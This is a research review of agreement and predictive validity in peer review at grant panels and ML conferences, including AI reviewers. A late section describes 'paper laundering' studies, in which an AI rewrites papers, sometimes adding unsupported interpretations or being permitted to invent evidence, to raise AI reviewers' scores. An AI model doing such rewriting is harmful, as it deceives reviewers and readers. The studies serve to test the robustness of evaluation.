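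Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, reconcile the findings differently, saying that panels can identify the top 2% but have essentially no ability to rank the rest of the top 20%. The data don't fully support this. The AUC of 0.54 covers the whole top 20%, including the top 2%, so it doesn't separately measure how well panels rank the grants between the two cutoffs. Fang and his co-authors did find that only grants with percentiles of 2 or better had significantly more citations than those with poorer scores. But differences between neighbouring scores can be too small to reach statistical significance and still add up to a real difference over 18 points. Li and Agha's curve keeps falling through that range, though less steeply than at the top.

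Gigerenzer and colleagues also mention the Matthew effect, in which established researchers attract both good scores and citations because they are established. When Li and Agha control for an applicant's record and background, the citation difference falls from 19.6% to 14.8%, so these factors explain about a quarter of it. Reputation that those controls do not measure could explain more.

The evidence that scores predict later results is weaker near the funding line. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a natural experiment at the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. US stimulus money let the institute fund 165 grants that its usual cutoff would have excluded. Per dollar, they produced about as many citations as 458 grants that met the cutoff, with no statistically clear difference. The samples are too small to show that the two groups were equally good.

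### Lone supporters and authors' own rankings

Average scores predict little, but they may hide a more useful signal. Some funders have introduced a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. Wang tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, asking which ones a conference should have accepted if it had room for a few more.

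Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules and, under each rule, selected a tenth as many papers as ICLR had accepted. Papers selected by average score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers chosen by lottery. Selecting papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the lottery (−1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 1.0). Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with identical average scores, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Citations hardly differed between the papers with such a reviewer and those without.

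The simple model of review scores predicts this, because one reviewer's departure from the average is mostly noise. But Wang could find citations for only 70% of the rejected papers. The study also used ordinary scores, not golden tickets, and a reviewer with only one golden ticket might choose more carefully.

Authors may know something about their papers that reviewers don't. Before the ICML 2023 reviews came out, Su and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by an author. At most about half of the papers in the sample could have been ranked first, so the authors did better than chance.

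Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than review scores do. The advantage is clear when they compare each author's top and bottom papers, but it nearly disappears when they use each signal to pick out highly cited papers, which is closer to practical use. In that test, 31.8% of the picks based on authors' rankings were correct, compared with 30.7% of those based on final review scores. Authors may also promote their favourite papers more, which would make their rankings partly self-fulfilling.

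### What citations miss

A citation shows that somebody found a paper worth mentioning, possibly as an example of a mistake. Lindner and Nakamura argue that researchers choose references largely to persuade readers, and so favour striking positive results over equally relevant weak or negative ones. They add that some studies with more than 1,000 citations have proved invalid or impossible to reproduce. Studies that judge reviewers by later citations count a rejection as a mistake if the paper later attracts citations, even if the reviewer was right to reject it because its result was false.

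The 2014 NeurIPS reviewer instructions covered soundness, clarity, originality and significance, and put potential impact in a separate question. They noted that a technically strong paper might lead to little further research. NeurIPS did not ask reviewers to forecast citations in the quality score, which partly explains a low correlation between the two.

A topic's popularity also affects citation counts. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between scores and citations rose in some fields and vanished in others. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests an AI model trained to predict citations, reports a figure of 0.49 for human scores. That figure needs particular care because it covers only rejected papers chosen for their high raw citation counts, which aren't adjusted for topic popularity.

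Average citation counts are a poor guide to the rare work that changes a field's direction. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) looked for such work among ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. The main measure, available for 62% of the submissions, is high when the research that later builds on a paper differs from the research the paper builds on. Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted papers did not differ detectably from rejected ones.

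That may mean reviewers cannot recognise a change of direction in advance, but the measure has weaknesses. It uses only citations between ICLR submissions, and it placed one winner of an ICLR best-paper award in the bottom tenth.

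## Why experts disagree, and trials of ways to raise agreement

Researchers explain disagreement between reviewers in four main ways. Submissions near the cutoff may be almost equally good. Reviewers may miss errors, give different weights to criteria such as novelty and rigour, or disagree about what makes research novel or important. These explanations call for different remedies. For example, training might help reviewers notice errors, but it cannot help them choose between two papers of equal merit.

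### Near-ties at the cutoff

Borderline papers account for many of the changed decisions. When the 2021 NeurIPS chairs asked about split decisions, about half of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Similarly, in the normal model, at that year's acceptance rate and committee reliability, 28% of papers have between a 25% and a 75% chance of acceptance by a randomly chosen committee, and these papers produce 57% of the splits. The other 43% come from papers on which more than 75% of committees would agree.

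Near-ties can turn a difference of opinion between reviewers into a different decision, but they cannot explain why the scores differ. The low correlation between reviewers is measured across all submissions, including those far from the cutoff.

### Missed errors

Reviewers do miss mistakes. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee cites two studies from medical journals on basic statistical errors that reviewers missed. But missed fatal errors explained few of the split decisions in either NeurIPS experiment.

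Smaller oversights might matter more. Lee describes an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to psychology journals. Two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely mentioned the same critical point, even to disagree about it. Each may have noticed only some of the problems that both would have acknowledged, or they may have noticed much the same things and written down only what seemed important to them.

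Oversights seem unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement. If they were, committee members could share what they had noticed, and discussion would make two committees' scores more alike. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely brought the scores closer, though reviewers may have discussed papers too briefly to share much.

### Different weights on the same criteria

Two reviewers can agree about every feature of two papers and still rank them in opposite orders if they weight those features differently. Suppose both give paper A 9 for novelty and 5 for rigour, and paper B 5 for novelty and 8 for rigour. A reviewer who puts 70% of the weight on novelty and 30% on rigour prefers A, by 7.8 to 5.9, while one who reverses those weights prefers B, by 7.1 to 6.2.

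Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argues that systematically favouring some criteria over others can distort what gets published and funded. Heesen (2021), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, replies that grant reviewers often cannot avoid this bias. Heesen's argument uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine several rankings or scores into one.

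In the figures that Lee collected, reviewers did not agree well on individual criteria. Their disagreement therefore can't come mainly from giving the criteria different weights, which would affect only their overall scores.

| Source of reviews | Criterion | Single-reviewer reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | Originality | 0.17 |
| | Methodology | 0.15 |
| | Scientific or theoretical merit | 0.16 |
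| *Educational Psychology* | Significance | 0.12 |
| | Research design | 0.23 |
| | Clarity of problem and assumptions | 0.22 |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | Importance of contribution | 0.28 |
| | Design and analysis | 0.19 |

The Australian reviewers agreed slightly less on these criteria than on their overall scores, which had a reliability of 0.19 to 0.21. Rigour is also not consistently easier to agree on than importance, since the two psychology journals had opposite results. However, reviewers may form an overall impression first and then choose criterion scores to match it, in which case disagreement about how to weight the criteria would also affect the criterion scores.

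### Disagreement about what counts as novel or important

Lee proposes a deeper explanation, drawn from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: reviewers who all value novelty may look for it in different places. Kuhn observed that two scientists can both value accuracy and still disagree about which of two theories is more accurate, because they care about different phenomena. A survey of 73 journal editors found broad agreement that significance, soundness and novelty matter. But medical journals tend to look for trials in which a new therapy beats the standard one, while social scientists prefer new effects to replications of old ones. Lee suspects that experts within a single field differ in this way too.

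The low agreement on individual criteria fits this explanation, but individual reviewers may also just be inconsistent. When Schmaling and Gallo asked grant reviewers to score the same summaries twice, about 39% of the variation between reviewers did not last two weeks. Differences that disappear so quickly probably don't reflect settled views of what matters in science.

### Co-authors disagree too

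The NeurIPS 2021 author survey shows that people who know the papers well also disagree about them. Before any reviews came out, Rastogi and colleagues asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their papers by scientific contribution. They collected 1,357 cases in which two co-authors ranked the same two joint papers. When neither declared a tie, the co-authors put the papers in opposite orders 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings.

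Under the normal model, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between two co-authors' opinions. Two single reviewers with a reliability of 0.26 would order a pair of papers differently 42% of the time, and two full NeurIPS committees 30% of the time. Co-authors therefore seem to agree more than two reviewers do, but no more than two committees do.

Disagreement between co-authors about their own papers suggests that carelessness is not the only reason reviewers disagree. Co-authors know their papers far better than a reviewer with a stack of submissions does, so they should rarely disagree if careful reading were enough to produce agreement.

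The survey doesn't show how much of the disagreement between reviewers is unavoidable, though. Co-authors may favour the papers they led, a motive that reviewers lack. Two papers by the same team may also be unusually close in quality. Co-authors returned only about a third of the requested rankings. Since co-authors still agreed more than single reviewers do, haste and unfamiliarity could explain some of the reviewers' disagreement.

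Authors' rankings of papers seem to contain some shared information. Co-authors agreed on 68% of the pairs of papers, and Su and colleagues found that authors' rankings at another conference predicted citations. These data are compatible with a weaker conclusion than the one Rastogi and colleagues suggest in their summary for Communications of the ACM, that judging a paper may have "no objective right answer".

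Authors were much worse at predicting decisions. The survey included the share of submissions NeurIPS had accepted in recent years, about 21%, yet authors' median estimate of their own paper's chance of acceptance was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%. Estimates of up to 35% were fairly accurate, but higher estimates had no relation to the actual acceptance rate.

The average squared error of the predictions was 0.36 for authors the conference had invited to review and 0.33 for those it had invited to be area chairs or senior area chairs. Predicting a 25% chance of acceptance for every paper would have given an error of about 0.19. Some authors may have exaggerated their chances in case their answers leaked, although the survey promised confidentiality. If authors believed their estimates, many would have taken an ordinary rejection for a reviewer's mistake.

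### Is low agreement a failure?

Many studies of peer review use standards from psychological testing. Lee lists typical single-rater reliabilities of over 0.9 for intelligence tests, over 0.7 for personality tests, about 0.6 for essay marking and about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test. Peer review is closer to the Rorschach figure than to the one for essay marking. Some researchers want reviewers to reach 0.8 or 0.9.

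Lee objects that judging peer review by how often reviewers agree assumes each submission has a single quality that all reviewers are trying to measure. Editors often choose one reviewer for theoretical knowledge and another for statistics. If a paper has a strong theory and weak statistics, these reviewers should give it different scores. On this view, it would be better to test whether two editors with such reviews would make the same decision, but Lee found little or no research on that.

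The NeurIPS experiments come close to that test, because they compared whole committees, including the area chairs who weighed the reviews. One committee still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Complementary expertise may justify some of the disagreement between individual reviewers, but it does not make the final decisions consistent.

Harnad considers some disagreement healthy and even essential to science, and he criticises the NSF experimenters for writing as if disagreement and randomness were the same thing. Reviewers who disagree for good reasons may together make a better decision than reviewers who all think alike. That seems right if somebody hears both sides, but in a consistency experiment each committee hears only its own members.

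Stephen Cole, one of those experimenters, answered in a commentary published with Cicchetti's review. Cole attributed low reliability to a lack of consensus at the research frontier in every field, not to the review system or biased reviewers. In Cole's view, physics journals handle this well because they publish most submissions and let readers decide which are useful. Sociology journals reject most papers on the judgment of two or three referees, which creates a widespread sense of unfairness, so Cole wanted them to accept more.

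Funders cannot do the same with a fixed budget. In his commentary, printed with Cicchetti's review, Cole urged them to admit publicly that many rejected proposals are as good as many funded ones, and to treat appeals sympathetically. A successful appeal would sometimes take money from the next round of applicants.

The strongest complaint about inconsistency is that luck can decide the outcome. Lee accepts that this can happen even when every reviewer has good reasons, because the decision depends on whose reasons the editor happens to hear. An applicant can lose a career-making grant this way whether the reviewers were careless or thoughtful. Lee suggests judging fairness across a whole field. A high rejection rate does less harm where authors can try many good journals, but that is little help to someone whose field has only one major funder.

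### Trials of feedback and training

If reviewers disagree partly because they use the scale differently, showing them how their scores compare with other people's might help them agree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) tested this at Norway's Foundation Dam by randomly assigning 19 reviewers to receive individual feedback and 23 to receive a general report.

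The individual reports compared each reviewer's scores with the whole committee's. Reviewers received one just before the 2018 review period and another ten days before it ended, when they could still change their scores. The general report gave only the number of proposals in the previous round and the distribution of all scores. Reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 10. The analysis used 2,398 pairs of reviews in which both reviewers belonged to the same group.

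| | General report, 2017 | General report, 2018 | Individual reports, 2017 | Individual reports, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between two scores | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Reliability of two reviewers' average | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Agreement on whether a proposal was eligible | 86% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

The gap shrank in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Agreement on eligibility rose only in the group with the general report. Hesselberg and colleagues cannot explain this and suspect it is an artefact. Across all proposals, the reliability of three reviewers' average score rose from 0.33 to 0.43, which implies an increase from about 0.14 to 0.20 for a single reviewer. Everyone received a report, so the trial cannot show whether feedback, experience or a different set of proposals caused the rise.

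The trial had so few reviewers that it could have missed a modest benefit. But a large benefit was unlikely, because such feedback mainly corrects reviewers' harshness or leniency, which caused little of the disagreement at NeurIPS in 2014 or in the larger Norwegian study.

Training produced a more impressive result in an earlier trial by Sattler and colleagues, which Hesselberg and colleagues summarise. Participants who watched an 11-minute video reached an intraclass correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for those who received only written information. However, participants in both groups were matching written criteria to points on the scoring scale, not reviewing proposals. The trial shows that people can quickly learn what the scores mean, but not that they will then agree about a real proposal.

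A systematic review of five studies of journal reviewers found that training did not improve the quality of their reports, though the review did not measure agreement. In a survey of 57 funders, only 9% of reviewers had received any training, while 64% said they would be interested.

### Changing the form or adding reviewers

Many forms already ask for separate scores on each criterion. These scores help a chair see where reviewers disagree, but given the low reliabilities in the table above, there is little reason to expect that adding them up would increase agreement. A fixed formula would remove differences in how reviewers weight the criteria, but it would impose one set of weights on everyone.

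Asking reviewers to rank submissions instead of rating them removes the effect of leniency, because a harsh reviewer and a generous one can produce the same ranking. But leniency has so little effect that removing it would probably raise agreement only slightly. Rankings could be more useful for breaking ties on short rating scales, though a conference reviewer ranks only a handful of papers. AIBS's *Our Bibliography of Peer Review Literature* lists a 2023 article by Gallo, Pearce, Lee and Erosheva on a combined approach called "score, then rank".

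Adding reviewers is the most dependable way to raise committee reliability, but the calculation assumes that each additional reviewer works as hard as the others. Andrew Colman, a psychologist who also commented on Cicchetti's review, doubted this. In experiments on "social loafing", people make less effort when they share responsibility. But the loss would have to be large to cancel the benefit. If NeurIPS doubled its committees from four reviewers to eight, single-reviewer reliability would have to fall from 0.26 to about 0.15 for the larger committees to be no more consistent than the current ones.

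Cole objected for a different reason, arguing that a larger sample only gives a better estimate of what the average expert thinks. That could make it harder to publish work that goes against current ideas. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers*, a simulation of journal publishing, found that differences between reviewers create luck that none of the systems it modelled could counteract effectively.

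### Partial lotteries

Some funders have stopped trying to remove chance and have made it an official part of the decision. In a partial lottery, reviewers first assess the proposals, and a random draw then decides between some of them. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe two main designs:

- **A draw above a threshold.** Reviewers remove proposals below a minimum standard, and the funder draws the winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and others have used similar schemes.
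- **A draw around the funding line.** The Swiss National Science Foundation, which started its lottery in 2019, estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws from those whose range includes it.

A lottery does not make decisions more consistent. The table applies the normal model to the 2021 NeurIPS figures. Each of the two committees holds its own lottery when the rule requires one.

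| Rule for accepting 22.7% | Flip rate | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest scores | 49% | 37% |
| Accept the top 15%, then draw half of the next 15.4% | 51% | 39% |
| Draw from the top 40% | 64% | 52% |

A lottery across a wide range of scores discards information from the reviewers, but one limited to proposals near the cutoff loses very little, because scores there contain little information about which proposals are better.

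Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who knows exactly how scores relate to quality never gains on average by randomising, because at least one of the selections a lottery could produce must be as good as their average. They justify lotteries differently, for funders who cannot put probabilities on their uncertainty. If two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant, a fixed choice may be the wrong one, but a coin toss guarantees the better proposal a 50% chance.

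A more practical argument for partial lotteries is that they save time. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) quotes the UK Metascience Unit's explanation that panellists can "agree to disagree" about similar applications near the funding line.

The usual lottery designs still leave some applicants dependent on a single reviewer. Suppose two proposals are in a draw for one remaining grant, so each has a 50% chance. If one reviewer raises a third proposal's score by a point and this brings it into the draw, its chance rises from zero to a third, and the chances of the other two fall to a third. In data from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose that the chance of winning should instead rise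 steadily with the score. In one of their examples, four candidates compete for two places with chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

Lotteries may also change who applies and how they take rejection. The British Academy began using one in 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), both applicants and winners became more diverse over the next three years, and the scheme was extended to 2028. The academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). These are comparisons over time without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

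A draw treats everyone in it equally, whereas an unlucky choice of reviewers puts some people at a disadvantage. But reviewers still decide who enters the draw, so a prejudice they share can exclude people beforehand.

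## How consistent AI reviewers are

Adding reviewers makes decisions more consistent, but conferences struggle to find enough people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reviewed 22,977 papers for AAAI-26, a general AI conference, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. Whether such reviews would make decisions more consistent depends on how much AI reviewers agree with one another. Agreement wouldn't necessarily make decisions better, since AI reviewers could agree on poor judgments.

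### Two runs are not two experts

Researchers can copy the NeurIPS design by running one AI reviewer twice, or two different models, on the same papers and measuring how often the decisions differ. They can then compare that rate with the 23.0% disagreement rate of the 2021 committees.

Two runs of one model, however, share the same training and therefore the same biases and blind spots, so they are not equivalent to two independent experts. They differ mainly because the software chooses its words partly at random. Without that randomness, they would agree on nearly everything, even if their decisions were bad. The closest human equivalent is asking one reviewer to score the same text again, as Schmaling and Gallo did. It is better to compare two models from different companies, although they were probably trained on much of the same text.

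The same AI model can score a paper differently when it is run again with the same prompt. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested six models on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language-processing conferences. They ran four of the models three times with each prompt. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and they differed by more than half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 for 22.1%. Changing the prompt made some models much harsher or more generous, and no prompt worked best for every model. A disagreement rate therefore applies only to the models and prompts tested.

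### Four models choose the top quarter

The experiment most similar to the NeurIPS ones is in the appendix of *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software that rewrites papers. It tested two OpenAI models (o1 and o3) and two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on about 2,700 papers from recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences.

The AI reviewed each paper using a rubric that an automated search had chosen because its scores predicted citations. It then used the reviews to pick the better paper in each of up to 20,000 pairs. A rating system designed for chess players turned these results into a ranking, and the top 25% counted as accepted. Zhao and colleagues ran each model twice to see how well it agreed with itself, and also compared every model with the others.

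Models from the same family (the two OpenAI models or the two Google ones) disagreed least often. Many pairs from different families also disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees, but some disagreed more often than random choices would. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation can be significantly more consistent than human peer review.

That is true of reruns and of models from the same company, but the design favours the AI. Each paper appears in about 15 of the 20,000 comparisons, which averages out much of the randomness within a run. Comparing two runs is therefore like comparing two large committees whose members all have the same tastes.

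The results between families are more informative. Two committees that each accept a random quarter of the papers disagree on 37.5% of them. If two models' ratings both tracked quality even slightly, the models should disagree less often than that. When they don't, at least one of them is probably not tracking quality, unless opposing biases happen to cancel out the agreement. A model can therefore agree closely with itself and with others in its family while ranking papers by something that another company's model doesn't measure. The ratings do carry some information, since papers with higher ratings were more likely to have been accepted by the conferences. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may agree more.

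### Predicting a conference's decisions

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built an automated reviewer to judge papers written by its own AI system. The first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write five reviews of each paper and then, acting as area chair, combine them. The researchers compared its verdicts with ICLR's decisions on 500 papers from 2022. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, and on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen.

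Both took their human benchmark from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and checked how well the other committee's matched them, leaving out withdrawn papers. The table shows their published figures and the kappas and simple baselines calculated from them.

| | Second NeurIPS committee | AI, 2024 version | AI, 2026 version, older papers | AI, 2026 version, 2025 papers |
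|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy if it rejected every paper | 0.73 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| F1 score if it accepted every paper | 0.42 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The *F1 score* combines the share of the conference's accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts with the share of the reviewer's acceptances that the conference also accepted. The 2024 column has ranges because the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures differ slightly.

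*The AI Scientist* called its AI reviewer's F1 score of 0.57 "superhuman" because the human score was 0.49. But F1 rises with the share of papers that a conference accepts, and that share was higher in the ICLR samples used to test the AI than in the NeurIPS sample behind the human score. In the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat the human score, with 0.55, even though it accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected along with all those ICLR had accepted.

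Accuracy has a similar problem, since the second NeurIPS committee would also have scored 73% by rejecting every paper. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and by that measure the AI reviewer agreed with ICLR's decisions about as well as the two NeurIPS committees agreed with each other.

Accuracy against real decisions can be compared with agreement between committees, but only after correcting for acceptance rates, and ideally on the same papers. The comparison shows how well the AI predicts decisions, not whether it could make them. The error rates in Lu and colleagues imply that their reviewer accepted about 58% of the older papers and 66% of those from 2025, whereas ICLR had accepted about 35% and 44%, so a conference that relied on the reviewer would accept far too many papers.

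A system can also predict decisions without understanding the research. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, trained a simple classifier on past ICLR decisions, using word frequencies and counts of features such as figures, equations and citations. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it scored the accepted one higher 70% of the time. The corresponding figures for the AI reviewer in Lu and colleagues are 69% for older papers and 65% for those from 2025. The samples differ, and the classifier had the advantage of training on ICLR's decisions, but its result shows that a system can reach this level of accuracy without judging whether a proof or an experiment is sound.

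The test also makes it hard to show that an AI is better than a committee. Under the normal model with the 2021 figures, a second committee would match about 78% of the first committee's decisions. An AI that perfectly judged the opinion reviewers share would match only about 83%, because the decisions are partly luck.

The 2024 paper made another comparison that favours the AI, because it compared the AI with an average of human reviewers but compared human reviewers with each other. The AI's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14. An average is easier to predict than one person's score. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one more human reviewer should correlate at about 0.23 with the average of four others, so the AI did slightly worse than an extra person would.

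### Trials at real conferences

The AAAI-26 pilot is the largest live trial of AI reviews so far, but it did not measure consistency. Every paper in full review received at least two human reviews and one review labelled as AI-generated. The AI gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, of which about 2,000 concerned AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 47% of the committee members who responded said the AI had found problems that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. The respondents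 were volunteers who knew which reviews came from an AI, so their opinions are weak evidence of quality.

Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers. Their system found 64% of 783 errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on those affecting a paper's significance (45%). Respondents likewise complained most often about its judgment of novelty and importance. This suggests AI reviews could reduce disagreements caused by missed errors, but missed errors explained few of the split decisions at NeurIPS.

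Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Even so, future consistency experiments would have to account for such reviews. Two committees that read the same AI review are no longer independent, and they might agree more often just because they made the same mistake.

Other conferences have tested AI as an assistant. In 2025, ICLR ran a randomised trial, covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. Zhao and colleagues say the feedback made reviews more specific and easier to act on. Neither result shows whether reviewers agreed with each other more.

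In 2026, NeurIPS designed an experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers, separately for each paper, to work without AI, to use it freely or to use it with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. If enough papers have two reviewers in the same group, the experiment could also show whether AI assistance brings their scores closer together. But each paper has only one committee, so closer scores would not show that a second committee would have agreed with the first.

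Two more projects kept AI out of the decisions. ICML offered authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 submission deadline, and reviewers never saw the feedback. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study of how useful and accurate AI reviews are at a language-processing conference. According to Baumann and colleagues, authors there see the AI reviews only after replying to the human ones.

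### Agreement that people do not share

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews, partly because they agree too much with one another. They had GPT and Claude models review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

A single AI reviewer predicts a person's score about as well as another person does. The correlation between AI and human reviewers is 0.15, and Hatzel and colleagues quote a correlation of about 0.14 between human reviewers from the same study. A problem appears when a committee has several AI reviewers, because they mostly agree on things that people do not see.

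The table's figures come from the simple model of scores used for human committees, with an assumed correlation of 0.15 between one AI score and one human score. If Baumann and colleagues instead correlated AI scores with average human scores, the AI reviewers do worse than the table shows.

| Reviewers | Correlation between two such groups | Correlation with the opinion that human reviewers share |
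|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| One AI | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Four people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Four AIs | 0.79 | 0.51 |

Two groups of four AIs would agree with each other far more than two groups of four people would, but each AI group would match the shared opinion of human reviewers less closely than a human group would. Adding more AIs would not fix this, because their correlation with that opinion levels off at 0.57. By the same calculation, adding one AI to four people helps about as much as adding a fifth person. These estimates are rough because they come from only 60 papers, but they suggest that it is reasonable to add one AI review to a human committee but not to replace the committee with AIs.

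AI reviewers may agree about real merits that hurried people miss, and correlations cannot rule that out. But the text of their reviews suggests that some of the agreement arises because they raise the same points about many different papers. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of *different* papers were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Human reviews averaged 0.47, Claude's 0.55 and GPT-5.1's 0.65. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

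Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI-written reviews predicted decisions at ICLR 2026. Among 8,015 papers that received both, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. The real difference is probably smaller, because only about a fifth of that year's reviews were AI-generated, so the human averages were usually based on more scores. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked AI-written.

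That share of AI-written reviews could lower the disagreement rate in a repeat of the NeurIPS experiment without any improvement in the decisions. If a fifth of reviews come from AI and each committee has four reviewers, both committees would have at least one AI-written review for about 35% of papers.

Baumann and colleagues point out that averaging partly cancels different people's mistakes, but not the mistakes that AI models share. Cortes and Lawrence's warning against making consistency a goal in itself therefore applies even more to AI, because many conferences might use the same few models.

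### Rewriting papers to please an AI

Shared preferences also let authors tailor their papers to AI reviewers. In another test, Baumann and colleagues gave an AI the text of each of the 60 papers, along with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper without running new experiments. They call this "paper laundering", and it cost about 25 cents per paper. They tried four prompts, two models as rewriters and three as reviewers. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriters were GPT models, but the scores Claude gave also rose, so an author does not need to know which model will review the paper.

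Higher scores after a rewrite are not always a sign of cheating. Zhao and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers and engineers 364 pairs of original and AI-revised papers, and at least two of the three judges preferred the revised version in 79% of cases. Human reviewers might also give a clearer paper a better score. But Baumann and colleagues found that many of the more substantial changes were interpretations that the experiments did not support. An AI reviewer that rewards such changes is too easy to fool for a conference to rely on.

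Hatzel and colleagues tested a longer process, in which one model reviewed and edited each paper ten times. They also reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly to see how much scores vary without edits.

| Instructions to the editing model | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Prompt based on Baumann and colleagues' | 31% | 25% |
| Anything that helps, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

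Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, but also for 27% without any edits, so the real effect is small. It was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, 42% of which scored higher after the edits. The prompt based on the one by Baumann and colleagues had no clear effect. Allowing the model to invent evidence raised scores less than cosmetic editing did, perhaps because the model rarely invented any. The same model edited and reviewed the papers, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to another reviewer.

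The two studies differ on how easily authors can game AI reviewers, but in both, scores changed even when the science did not. Ordinary consistency tests miss this weakness because they use papers that nobody has rewritten to raise their scores.

In November 2026, Yang and Wang compared two publicly available models that predict whether a paper will be accepted. Both are versions of the same small language model, but one was trained on ICLR papers and the other on papers from several machine-learning venues. The two models' rankings of 198 ICLR papers correlated at 0.60. Yang and Wang then had an AI rewrite single paragraphs of each paper, and removed rewrites that changed the facts or the strength of the claims. When the models ranked the remaining rewrites of each paper, the average correlation was only 0.05. A word-based classifier also ranked whole papers much as the models did, but showed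 no detectable agreement with either on which rewrites were better.

One reason for caution is that the rewrites changed the models' scores by an average of only 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space changed them about half as much. Random sensitivity does not explain the whole result, though. Each model ranked the rewrites in much the same order after the extra space, with correlations of about 0.75, so its ranking was fairly stable even though it differed from the other model's.

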